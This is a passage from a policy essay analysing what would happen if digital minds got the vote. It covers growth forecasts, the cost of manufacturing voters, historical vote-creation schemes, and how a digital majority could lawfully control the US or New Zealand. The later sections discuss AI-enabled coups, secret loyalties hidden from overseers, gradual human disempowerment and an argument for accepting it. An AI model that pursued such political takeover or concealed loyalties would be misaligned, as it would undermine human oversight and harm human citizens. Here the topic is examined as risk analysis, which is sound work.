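These calculations start only once digital minds exist, which may not be for a long time. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimate of the chance that a conscious digital mind would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both AI specialists and researchers on digital minds, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, although only seven forecasters took part.

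Respondents thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (median 50%) than a brain simulation (15%). If they are right, the digital minds that could multiply soonest have a more disputed claim to the vote than brain simulations do.

Caviola and Saad then asked how quickly digital minds' collective welfare capacity (their total capacity to be benefited or harmed) would grow, again assuming a first machine-learning mind by 2040. The median respondent expected it to match the capacity of 1,000 humans within one year of the first digital mind, 1 million within two, 1 billion within five and 1 trillion within ten. On that path, capacity would double roughly every three and a half months between years two and five, and would pass the equivalent of 245 million humans between years four and five.

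These figures measure welfare capacity rather than the number of voters. Respondents were asked to consider only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, so if some minds had far more, the number of minds would be lower than these figures. Most respondents doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first decade, so the figures are a reasonable rough guide to numbers. However, they cover the whole world and include minds that no state would have enfranchised.

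The mean estimates were also much longer than the medians. Excluding people who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Several described their answers as highly speculative. One suggested that people might create a million digital minds within five years without much thought. The next thousandfold increase could take hundreds of years if people then realised what they had done and stopped, or only a couple more years if the minds wanted to reproduce. A catastrophe could also destroy the infrastructure that keeps the minds running.

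The respondents who expected rapid growth did so because training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy. A developer who can create one digital mind therefore probably already has the hardware to run thousands or millions. This makes the 10,000 initial voters in the first table look cautious for machine-learning systems, though that number may still be realistic for emulations, or for a law that enfranchises candidates one at a time.

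### What would slow the growth

Chip production is the most immediate limit. Li and Bye treat high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck and add that slow construction of data centres could delay the use of finished chips. Digital minds would also compete for hardware with every other use of AI. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A shortage would keep prices high and leave less hardware for anyone who wanted to run a mind for its own sake.

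Energy would limit the number of digital minds far more if each mind needs a lot of computation. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that efficiency, 245 million minds would use about 160 gigawatts if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly a third of average American electricity generation. If each needs 10¹⁷, they would use more than thirty times what the country generates. The power supply cannot triple every year, so the later dates in the hardware table are probably too early unless chips become far more efficient.

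Current AI agents need much less power. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays real work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Nvidia's GB300 system served about 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At the GB300's rate, 245 million agents would need about 4 gigawatts, or about 16 watts each, which is slightly less than a human brain uses. If enfranchised digital minds were this efficient, limited electricity would not keep humans in the majority.

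Shulman and Bostrom describe population growth that could continue until the wages of digital minds equal the cost of producing and running them. While a mind earns more than it costs, its maker can profit by creating another, but each new mind competes with the existing ones for work and so lowers wages. Once wages no longer cover the cost of an extra copy, the population grows only as fast as running costs fall or demand for its work rises. This is a weak safeguard for human voters, because growth need not stop before digital voters outnumber them, and wages at that level might be too low for a human to live on. The limit also would not restrain anyone who created minds for their votes and was willing to run them at a loss.

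Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also mentioned legal limits on production, ethical opposition to creating digital minds in large numbers, and developers keeping early digital minds for internal use and monitoring them. Some doubted that competing developers and states would coordinate in time.

### What counts as one voter

All these figures assume that officials can count digital minds. Emulations that run separately would be fairly easy to count, since each has its own memories and continuing life. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and agents, are much harder to count. A model is a file of numbers that a developer can load onto many machines. Each loaded copy can handle many conversations at once, and, as Schwitzgebel notes, the processing for these conversations is spread over several processors.

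If each model had one vote, the leading developers' products would add perhaps a few dozen voters, and digital voters might never outnumber humans. If each conversation had a vote instead, those on a single product could outnumber the American electorate, since ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025. Wccftech reported results in which one GB300 chip supported about 57 agents, so counting sessions rather than chips would multiply the number of digital voters by about 57, the equivalent of nearly six doublings.

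A single conversation is a poor candidate for a voter because it may last only a few minutes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's condition that a citizen's capacities must persist over time would rule out most conversations. An agent that keeps its own memories and plans for months is a more plausible voter, but there are fewer of them. Estimates of the number of agents already vary with the definition. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026, far below the tens of millions of sessions that Li and Bye think the world's new chips could support. Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable rule for counting digital minds. They judged that most of their questions did not depend heavily on having one, but an electoral register would depend heavily on such a rule.

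Schwitzgebel imagines AI persons who save money by running their duplicates at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. With enough memory to hold them, the same processors could run ten or a hundred times as many minds. A mind at a hundredth of normal speed would still get more than three and a half days of thinking a year, which is enough to choose a candidate. A paused mind needs only storage, and its owner could wake it to vote and then pause it again. Unless the law required voters to run for some minimum time, far more minds could be registered to vote than the hardware can run at once.

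## Creating voters with computing power

Whoever pays for the hardware that runs digital minds could decide how many voters exist and, to a large extent, how they vote. A company, a party, a government or one rich person could rent or build enough computing power, then find or train a mind that supports their cause. They could test the mind before copying it, since Bostrom and Shulman point out that populations of copies supply large amounts of data for predicting how such minds behave. A buyer could put one copy through thousands of mock elections, with different candidates and news, and keep only a mind that votes as the buyer wants in nearly all of them. The buyer would then make the copies, register each one in the chosen district and keep them running until the polls close.

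Human recruits have to travel to a district and live there. Courts and legislatures have never had to decide where a digital mind lives. If it counts as living wherever its hardware is, a buyer can pick a closely fought district that has a data centre and send the copies there over a network shortly before the deadline.

Such a buyer would force the choice that Bostrom and Shulman described, between modifying the equal vote and regulating the creation of minds. They had in mind voters who reliably support a cause. People have always been able to raise children in the hope of gaining voters, but this is slow and the children often disagree with them. If digital minds could be created quickly and reliably voted as their creators wished, an equal vote for each mind would give the most power to whoever could afford the most minds.

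Bostrom and Shulman also suggest combining the two remedies. Copies made illegally could have less political power than similar minds made lawfully, which would reduce both the incentive to make them and the damage if someone did. They hold that a being's origin should not affect its moral status, but they think equal status is compatible with unequal treatment when there are strong practical reasons for it. But the copies would then lose political power because of an offence that someone else committed before they existed.

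### Self-copiers and owners

Unlike a human who commissions copies of some other mind, a digital mind that copies itself doesn't need to train the copies, because they start with its opinions. However, they also start with its ambitions. The AI in Stone's story badly wants to be president, and so, at first, would each of its 250 million copies. Philosophers call a goal indexical when it refers to whoever holds it, as "I want to be president" does. Bostrom and Shulman's point about copying applies to minds with non-indexical goals, which stay the same whoever holds them. An AI that wants lower taxes gains a million allies by making a million copies of itself, but if it wants high office, the copies will compete with it unless it has settled beforehand which of them will stand.

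A human owner can avoid this problem by choosing a mind with no ambitions of its own. The owner also controls the hardware and could threaten to switch off any voter who disobeyed. Ordinary laws against intimidation would cover that threat if anyone found out about it, but they would not stop an owner from selecting a mind that already agreed, since the owner would not have to threaten or pay anyone.

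A state could more easily justify restricting owners who create voters than digital minds that copy themselves. A digital mind can at least argue that copying is its way of having children, whereas a company that orders a million voters is manufacturing them. Owners could blur the distinction by training a mind to want to copy itself and then lending it the money, so a rule against commissioned voters would have to take into account who paid for the hardware. The rule would also do little to stop a government, which could run the minds in public data centres, grant them citizenship and set the registration deadline itself.

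### A million duplicates

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, imagines "Robo-Elon", a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates before an election. The case is hard because each duplicate seems to deserve a vote. Schwitzgebel first describes Shriya, an AI scientist who duplicates herself so that one can work while the other looks after their newborn. If the second Shriya had no rights, people could create duplicates of themselves to do the work they hate. She seems to deserve the same legal protection and voting rights as the first. The same reasoning applies to each of Robo-Elon's duplicates, so the state must either let one person swing the election or treat a million people worse than they seem to deserve.

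Schwitzgebel then supposes that Robo-Elon makes the duplicates the day before the census. The American census counts residents whether or not they can vote, so it would include the duplicates if the law counted them as persons. The totals determine how many of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives each state receives. After the 2020 census the average district had about 760,000 people, so a million extra residents would normally bring a state one more seat, and one more vote in the Electoral College, for the next decade. The state's existing voters would gain the extra influence, which gives human politicians a reason to welcome digital residents who cannot vote. Southern states gained seats in a similar way before the Civil War, when the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population.

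Whoever makes the copies may not have to support them afterwards. Schwitzgebel's earlier blog post *how robots and monsters might break* (2015) imagines a being that splits into a million individuals, claims a vote and a welfare payment for each, and then merges back into one person who remembers all their lives. On one view, no one has died, and the votes would still count even though the extra citizens no longer need housing.

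### The cost of a manufactured vote

A manufactured vote costs the hourly price of running one mind multiplied by the number of hours the law requires the voter to exist. Suppose an hour on one H100-equivalent costs $2, roughly the rental price in 2025. A mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second would then cost $2 an hour, and one that needs 10¹⁷ would cost $200. If digital minds are as cheap to run as current coding agents, about 57 of them could share one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. At an assumed $6 an hour for the chip, each mind would cost about ten cents an hour.

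The required hours depend on the rule. A duplicate made for the census needs to exist for about a day. In *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, the judge Craig Karsnitz (2026) explains that Delaware towns other than Wilmington may not require more than 30 days' residence, which is 720 hours. The seven-year wait that Schwitzgebel considers is about 61,300 hours.

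| Running cost per hour | One day | 30 days | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $2.40 | $72 | $6,100 |
| $2 | $48 | $1,440 | $123,000 |
| $200 | $4,800 | $144,000 | $12.3 million |

These figures are for copies that count as adults from the start. If every copy had to wait eighteen years after its creation, the cheapest vote would cost about $16,000 at constant prices. But prices probably wouldn't stay constant. If running costs halved every two years, the seven-year totals would fall by about 60%. Running the minds at a hundredth of normal speed while they waited could cut the totals by up to 99%, so a long wait would be expensive only if the law also required voters to spend the time thinking.

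OpenSecrets, an organisation that tracks money in American politics, estimated that spending on the 2024 presidential race would reach about $5.5 billion. That is around $35 for each of the 155 million votes cast, or half the price of the cheapest vote in the 30-day column. This average understates the cost of winning a vote through campaigning, because most people would have voted the same way without it and the two sides' spending partly cancelled out. Dividing the same sum by Trump's margin of 2.3 million votes gives about $2,400 a vote.

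Creating enough voters to overturn that margin 30 days before the election would cost about $166 million if each mind cost ten cents an hour to run, or 3% of what the campaigns spent. At $2 an hour, it would cost $3.3 billion. At $200 an hour, it would cost $331 billion and require 230 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as the world had at the end of 2026. The price of a vote would therefore depend almost entirely on how much computation a mind needs.

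These cost estimates all exclude what the minds could earn. If a digital mind's wages cover its hardware, its vote costs its owner nothing extra. A company that ran a million such minds for profit would have a million potential voters without having spent anything on politics. If it preferred minds that liked the company, perhaps because they worked harder, it could unintentionally build a loyal voting bloc.

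### Buying voters before computers

People have tried to create voters before, with mixed success. British landowners did it for centuries by dividing up property, because people had to own or occupy property to vote. Contemporaries called these voters "faggot voters", from an old word for a bundle of sticks that had come to mean men used to fill out a military roll.

In Scotland the qualification to vote was originally a feudal title called a superiority, which a lawyer could separate from the land. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Joseph Hume told the House of Commons in 1820 that in one county 18 of the 20 votes belonged to titles with no land attached. The Spectator put the 1831 price of a superiority at £600 to £1,200, depending on how many electors the county already had.

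The Reform Act of 1832 made votes cheaper to create, although it was meant to end this trade. In a February 1837 speech reported in Hansard, the Whig MP Edward Horsman described how an owner could get ten votes out of premises worth £100 a year. Ten men, often servants or clerks, each "bought" a tenth of the property for £200 they didn't have. Each signed a note for the money at 5% interest, or £10 a year. The owner then leased the premises back and owed each man £10 a year in rent, which cancelled out the interest. No money changed hands, and the owner never moved out. In another version, involving shares in a large estate, agents dated the deeds the last day of January, just in time for the six-month rule on registration.

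Horsman said the electoral roll in Selkirkshire had grown from 180 to 562 since 1832, and that 288 of those on it lived outside the county, whereas none had before. In Peeblesshire it had grown from 301 to 576. His speech is partisan evidence, since he was attacking the Conservatives and wanted an inquiry, but he admitted that his own side had started making votes too, which he presented as self-defence. A party that expects its opponents to manufacture voters has a strong reason to do the same, and digital minds would put parties in the same position.

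Conservatives won 10 Scottish seats in 1832, 22 in 1841 and only 9 in 1847. *‘a distant and whiggish country’*, a history of the party in these elections, credits the rise partly to vigorous local organisation and says fictitious votes became less effective over time. Creating voters did not remove the cost of campaigning. The Conservatives spent nearly £5,257 on the 1837 contest in Peeblesshire, about £9 for every name on the roll, and in border counties with many outside voters a good deal of money went on transporting them to the poll. Both parties were still creating such votes in Midlothian before the 1880 election, according to the Liberal Democrat History Group. William Gladstone won there anyway, by 1,579 votes to 1,368, according to the UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832 - 2019*.

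Parliament banned the practice for towns in 1867 and for counties in 1884, but let existing faggot voters keep their votes until they died. Digital minds given a similar concession might keep their votes indefinitely.

A religious commune in Oregon tried moving voters instead. In September 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began busing homeless people from across the United States to Rajneeshpuram, their settlement in Wasco County, offering free food and lodging. The commune called this charity. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* puts the cost at over $1 million and the peak number of newcomers at perhaps 3,500. They raised the settlement's population to about 7,000 in a county with roughly 12,000 registered voters, according to Offbeat Oregon.

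Oregon required only twenty days' residence, and the commune delivered more than 3,000 registration cards in time. The county clerk had stopped all new registrations a week earlier, citing probable fraud, and the state made each applicant attend a hearing. *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* (Berns, 1984) reported a plan to hire 50 lawyers to examine the applications. Officials accepted 14 of the roughly 200 people who came to the first hearing, and nobody from the commune came to the second. On election day, 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none of them voted in the county, state or federal contests.

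The commune spent about $300 per person it brought in and gained practically nothing. Many of the newcomers disliked the place and left, and some said its leaders had withheld food or bedding from people who refused to register. Officials could plausibly doubt that the rest meant to stay. A buyer of digital voters would avoid both problems, because the copies would sincerely support the cause and could live in the data centre indefinitely. Officials might still block them by suspending registration for everyone, as Wasco County did, but that also shuts out ordinary new voters and is hard to repeat at every election.

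The city charter of Newark, Delaware, gave each company that owned property one vote in referendums, however many properties it had. Developers often already had a separate company for each building to limit their legal liability, and one person could vote on behalf of all of them. In June 2018 the city asked voters in four questions for permission to borrow $27.6 million. Shannon (2019) reported in *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* that one lawyer for a development firm cast 31 votes and other people cast up to 10. All four questions passed by wide margins, so the company votes made no difference. The city council voted unanimously to end the practice, and the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 109* (2019) did so that July.

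Newark is the closest precedent for a company that runs digital minds as workers. The developers used their companies' votes once they discovered them, though they had not created the companies in order to vote. The city could fix the charter easily because humans were still a large majority and the companies had no claim to a vote for their own sake. A legislature that wanted to take votes away from digital minds would face citizens who could object.

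Companies can still vote elsewhere in Delaware. In the beach town of Fenwick Island, about 200 companies, trusts and partnerships have that right, including a 65-room hotel (Nissenbaum, *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections*, 2026). They cast 109 votes in 2024, or 23% of the total, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count cited in Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* (2026). The ACLU sued, arguing that these votes diluted human votes. Karsnitz dismissed the case in May 2026, holding that elections were equal because every ballot counted the same, and free because nobody had threatened or bribed a voter. Both conditions could also be met in an election where a million copies of one mind voted.

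The ruling left humans a possible argument. Karsnitz noted that the ACLU had not claimed that human voters were a minority, or that the companies usually voted as a bloc to defeat the candidates humans preferred. Both might be true of an electorate with many digital voters. But Karsnitz thought that a US Supreme Court decision of April 2026 had probably ended claims of this kind under the Voting Rights Act. The ACLU appealed, and in November the Delaware Supreme Court delayed its decision (Bouthier, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting*).

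### Taking power by lawful means

Most recent work on how a few people could use AI to take control of a country is about force or the abuse of office. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, focuses on AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It describes the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. Dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did that work, a would-be dictator would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

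Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Plotters could turn a country's existing forces against it, a private group could build its own AI-controlled army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The elected leader would still have to win elections or else cancel or rig them, which usually leads to a loss of legitimacy. Manufacturing digital voters would let the leader keep winning elections legally without depending on human voters, much as AI soldiers would free a ruler from depending on human soldiers who might refuse orders.

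The electoral route also avoids some of the defences against a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order because it is unlawful, and developers can train AI systems to do the same, but none of them would have that reason to refuse an order from a properly elected government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights for digital people could make takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. The digital minds would only have to qualify as voters, not outperform human experts at anything. Wiblin also mentions secret loyalties, which a developer could build into an AI system and which would be difficult to detect. The secret ballot would help to conceal them, because nobody could check whether a million apparently independent citizens had all voted for their maker's candidate.

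Creating digital voters would be a poor way to seize power quickly. Digital minds would already need the right to vote, everyone could see the electoral roll growing, and opponents could change the law or create voters of their own before election day. The method would be most useful to a government already in office, which could create voters gradually and use its majority to protect the rules that let it do so.

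### Rules aimed at copies

The usual proposals for handling copies would make Robo-Elon's plan harder, but they would not keep humans in the majority. A waiting period prevents anyone from creating voters just before a deadline and gives legislators time to react, but it only delays the growth. If copies share one vote, duplicating a mind gains nothing, but officials have to know which minds are copies. Schwitzgebel points out that makers could add random or deliberate variation, leaving no clear line between duplicating a mind and creating a new one. A yearly limit on copying prevents a sudden burst but not steady doubling, and it does not apply to minds that developers train from scratch. None of these rules would restrain a steadily growing population of distinct minds that had their own memories and opinions and no connection to any election. Such minds would have the best claim to full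 votes, and the only way to stop them from eventually outnumbering humans would be to limit the creation of all kinds of new minds.

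## What a digital majority could lawfully do

In most countries a limit on creating new minds would be an ordinary law, so a digital majority could repeal it. It could also repeal waiting periods and any rule that made copies share a vote. Human voters would then have little hope of regaining their majority. What else the digital majority could change, and how soon, would depend on the constitution and on where digital voters lived.

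### One chamber and one national vote

New Zealand comes close to simple majority rule. Its parliament has one chamber, and each party's share of the seats closely follows its share of a nationwide vote, so it hardly matters where a party's supporters live. About 3.7 million people enrolled for the 2023 election. Permanent residents can vote without becoming citizens.

Suppose 4 million digital minds joined the electoral roll and all voted for one party. After one election, its leader would become prime minister and pick the ministers in charge of the police, the armed forces and the tax authority. Its MPs could pass almost any law by a bare majority, apart from changes to a few electoral rules such as the voting age, which need the support of three-quarters of MPs or a referendum. The courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a judge who thought a new law unjust would still have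 to apply it. As judges retired, the government would choose their successors.

A digital majority could pass laws that fall mainly on humans without mentioning them. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to live more cheaply than humans, partly because physical housing and transport tend to cost more than the virtual equivalents that digital minds would use. A heavy land tax would therefore hurt humans far more, even if everyone paid the same rate. Letting data centres outbid farms for water would also hurt humans far more. Many constitutions require the state to compensate owners when it takes their property, but courts do not usually treat a tax as a taking, and humans who refused to pay it would be breaking the law.

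### Where American digital voters would have to live

A majority faces more obstacles in the United States, and most of them depend on where voters live. A bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and normally the president's signature. Each state elects two senators whatever its population, so the 26 least populous states elect 52 of the 100. Ratifying a constitutional amendment takes 38 states.

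The table ranks states by population. The population and adult counts come from the US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). The campaign group National Popular Vote reprints the official figures for adult citizens and turnout in *Voter turnout is higher in “battleground” states* (2026).

| Aim | States | Adults, July 2025 | Adult citizens | People who voted in 2024 |
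|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate majority | 26 smallest | 46.8 million | 43.6 million | 27.3 million |
| Ratifying an amendment | 38 smallest | 108.6 million | 100.3 million | 65.3 million |
| National majority | All 50 and Washington, D.C. | 269.8 million | 241.6 million | 156.9 million |

About 44 million digital voters could outnumber all adult citizens in the 26 smallest states if they spread out in proportion to each state's electorate. That is less than a fifth of the number they would need to do so nationally. If their population doubled every year, they would reach 44 million about two and a half years before crossover. If humans turned out as they did in 2024 and every digital citizen voted, 27.3 million would be enough. These thresholds assume that all digital voters vote the same way and all human voters oppose them, so a real contest could require fewer or more.

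Wyoming had 271,123 voters in 2024. Creating that many digital voters and maintaining them there for 30 days would cost about $20 million at the lowest rate calculated earlier, and could be enough to decide the state's two Senate seats. If all 44 million digital voters lived in California, they would outnumber its 26 million adult citizens but still elect only two senators. A court ruling on where a digital mind lives could therefore matter as much as the number of digital minds.

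Winning control of the Senate would take three elections over four years, because only about a third of the seats come up every two years. The 26 states elect 78 of the 435 representatives and 130 of the 538 presidential electors, so human voters elsewhere could keep the House and the presidency. But control of the Senate alone would let digital minds block federal legislation, including any law that limited copying or took away their vote.

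States gain or lose House seats only after each census. NDRC, a Democratic redistricting group, reports that population growth up to July 2025 would give Texas four more seats, but not until after the 2030 census. Suppose 100 million digital minds had settled in the 38 smallest states by then and the census counted them. Those states would go from 178 House seats to about 235, a majority, and from 254 electors to about 311, more than the 270 needed to elect a president. Digital voters might not win every district, but in most states a legislature they controlled could draw the district boundaries.

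A president elected this way would command the armed forces, and Congress would fund them. Tax and spending bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special procedure. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a Senate majority can change that practice, as it already has for judicial nominations. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Judges serve for life, so the courts would normally change slowly, but Congress sets the size of the Supreme Court by ordinary law and could add enough seats for new justices to outvote the existing ones.

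Either two-thirds of both houses of Congress or a convention can propose a constitutional amendment, and Congress must call a convention if 34 state legislatures ask for one. Digital majorities in the 38 smallest states could therefore seek an amendment through their legislatures, and then ratify it, without first winning the House or the presidency. Congress has never called such a convention and nobody knows how its delegates would vote, so control of 38 states might not be enough. An amendment passed this way could remove the right to compensation for property the government takes, along with almost any other protection.

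### A basic income that shrinks

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the conflict over money with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose in case AI takes human jobs. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to this income as humans and multiply quickly, an equal payment has to shrink. It can fall below what a human needs to live while still being enough for a digital mind.

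As an illustration, suppose the United States pays each of its 269.8 million adults $20,000 a year, at a total cost of $5.4 trillion, and never raises that total. A human needs $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for a person living alone. A digital mind costs $876 a year to run, at ten cents an hour, the lowest rate used earlier. One million digital minds join the scheme at the start, and their number doubles every year.

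| Years from the start | Digital recipients | Equal payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $19,926 |
| 6.1 | 67 million | $16,000 |
| 8.1 | 270 million | $10,000 |
| 12.5 | 5.9 billion | $875 |

For more than six years, the payment is less than a human needs but more than a digital mind needs. When it first falls short for humans, they are still four-fifths of the recipients, so they could vote to change the scheme. Two years later, the payment has halved and humans are losing their majority. A digital voter who receives $10,000 and needs $876 has no pressing reason to help them raise the payment.

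The example works only if digital minds are cheap to run. At $2 an hour, another rate used earlier, a digital mind would cost $17,520 a year and would run short of money before a human did. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little argument for assuming that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive. The objection is fair, but the assumption is reasonable because the price of computing has been falling for a long time.

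The same critique argues that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people think this wrongs everyone else, so a state could pay humans more for the same reason. This is a good reply to the claim that favouring humans must be discrimination, but the money would still run out. Paying each human $16,000 and each digital mind $876 would use up the $5.4 trillion once there were 1.2 billion digital minds, a little over ten years in. The state would then have to choose whom to pay less than they need, and the money that keeps one human alive for a year would keep 18 digital minds running.

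A fixed budget is the least realistic part of the example. Digital minds would work, and if tax revenue grew as fast as their population, the payment would not fall. But if competition drove their wages down to the cost of running them, they would have almost nothing to tax. The money would have to come from taxing whoever owned the land, chips and companies. Many of those owners might be human, and the digital majority would decide how much tax they paid. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that avoiding the problem seems to require favouring humans over digital minds with equal or greater need, restricting digital reproduction, or both.

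### Losing control without a crime

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control to AI slowly and without anyone planning it, rather than through the takeover people usually picture, in which machines deceive their makers or seize power by force. The paper argues that institutions serve humans partly because humans deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because institutions cannot run without humans. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which gives it a reason to educate and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

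If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and rely on automated offices and armies. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less, as politicians came to depend on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and how to write them. They also warn that redistribution could make humans more vulnerable, because people who live on state payments would no longer fund the state, and the state would gain economic power over them.

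In the basic-income example, a government that did not need humans' labour would keep paying them mainly because they could vote it out. If digital voters came to greatly outnumber them, humans would lose that last means of pressure without any law being broken.

Losing power lawfully in an election isn't usually called a loss of control, because the losers can win the next one by changing people's minds. Humans outnumbered by digital voters could still try to persuade them, but they could not win with human votes alone, even if they all agreed. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe partly because it would be permanent. It would be permanent under a digital majority that could always grow faster than the human minority, unless that majority chose to give some of its power back.

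In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving each AI instance one vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest, and that more freedom for AIs might speed up gradual disempowerment. But they also argue that digital people who could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive humans or try to seize power. If they are right, a state would have to weigh the risk that digital minds with the vote lawfully take control against the risk that those denied it take control by force.

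Digital minds could do all this without having alien values. Someone who uploads herself keeps her opinions but no longer needs farmland or clean air, so her interests as a voter change. Even a perfectly impartial electorate might vote against human interests. Shulman and Bostrom think that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful reason to favour the digital minds when energy was scarce. Humans already reason this way when a public health service declines to fund a treatment that extends life very little for its price. A digital majority could apply the same principles when deciding how much to spend on supporting humans.

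### The case for letting it happen

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that human disempowerment would not always be a disaster. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose much of their share of wealth and influence but continue to live alongside AIs. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of landowning aristocracies during the Industrial Revolution. As a class, aristocrats went from ruling their societies to playing a minor part, yet many prospered because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

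Barnett argues on moral grounds that what a mind is made of should not decide whether it may help shape the future. Parents accept that their children will grow up, gain legal freedoms and perhaps become powerful. He sees no principled reason to withhold those freedoms from an AI that has the mental capacities that justify them in a human, though he accepts that caution is sensible while people know so little about how AIs will behave. He also expects AIs with legal freedoms to have less reason to rebel.

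This argument seriously challenges anyone who thinks human rule is valuable in itself, but it is less reassuring about what a majority might do afterwards. Barnett would not call a transition peaceful if AIs stole humanity's wealth and left people dramatically poorer, or if they subverted the political process so that humans lost all their rights. But a digital majority could achieve similar results lawfully, by taxing human wealth and amending the constitution to remove rights. In Britain, the top rate of estate duty rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949, and many aristocratic families sold land to pay it. Those families could live comfortably without their estates, but humans taxed heavily enough by a digital majority could lose the food and farmland they need to survive.

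One reader of Barnett's essay raised a different problem with the comparison. People outside the aristocracy gained wealth by earning wages, but AIs that can be copied freely would probably earn only enough to cover their running costs. The reader added that a state could not offer them a basic income unless it controlled how many AIs people created, because otherwise anyone could bankrupt it by making more.

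An automated economy may well be rich enough to look after everyone, as a defender of peaceful disempowerment can argue. People could live on dividends, welfare payments, gifts from relatives or the few jobs for which customers prefer a human. But most of these incomes depend on property law or public spending, which the digital majority would control.

### Would the majority use its power?

Digital minds might not vote as a bloc. They would have different makers, occupations and histories, and even if they largely agreed on one question, they might not agree on the next. If they divided evenly between two parties, both parties would have to compete for human votes. Small groups with strong interests often do well in such contests. Farmers are less than 2% of American workers and still receive large subsidies, because they care about farm policy more than other voters do.

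That protection would be weakest where digital minds shared an interest, such as cheap electricity or the freedom to copy themselves. Humans would also have the most to lose on those questions. Digital voters might be easier to mobilise too. A digital mind could read every manifesto in a few minutes and vote in every election, and its designer might have made it more devoted to a cause than any human has ever been.

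Economic power might also shift first and make votes secondary. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the Virginia Law Review that the economic rights they propose for AIs would encourage peaceful trade with humans. AIs could grow rich through such trade without having the vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how wealth buys political influence, citing the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape policy and public attitudes. AIs running an economy could buy influence in the same way even if none of them could vote, and a human majority that depended on them might find it hard to refuse their demands.

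How much this weakens the worry about votes depends on who becomes rich. A few wealthy digital minds could influence governments as wealthy humans do, and would hardly need to vote. But if copying keeps wages close to running costs, most digital minds will be poor, and votes will be their only power. An obvious use of those votes would be to tax property. Opponents of a wide franchise in nineteenth-century Britain feared that poor voters would do this. Taxes rose a great deal after the franchise widened, though private property survived.

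Swamping also needs less technical progress than the economic route. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But once digital minds had the vote, their numbers could keep growing even if their abilities never improved.

Finally, the majority might treat humans well, which would take only a small share of its resources if the economy grew enough. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving humans 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest, and suggest that humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything. If the economy grew to ten thousand times its present size, 0.01% of it would equal everything humanity now produces. The Effective Altruism Forum critique notes that they do not explain why so small a share would be nearly as good. Presumably the reason is that extra wealth matters less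 to people who already have plenty. That seems right for food and housing, but less so for anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth, which a digital majority might want for other purposes.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that people already accept the cost of protecting expensive minorities, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison with the elderly is the most encouraging, but young people support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Healthy people likewise know they could become disabled. Digital voters would lack this motive because they will not become biological humans as they age. Their reasons for protecting humans would have to be more like people's reasons for protecting rhinos, which depend on sympathy and on the land not being too valuable for anything else.

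## Minority governments that restricted the vote, and how they ended

Humans could avoid depending on a digital majority's sympathy by never giving digital minds the vote. This is the simplest safeguard, since the state would not have to count copies, limit their creation or decide where they live. But once digital minds outnumbered humans, the same voting law would make the state a minority regime, a government that keeps power for a minority of the population by limiting who may vote.

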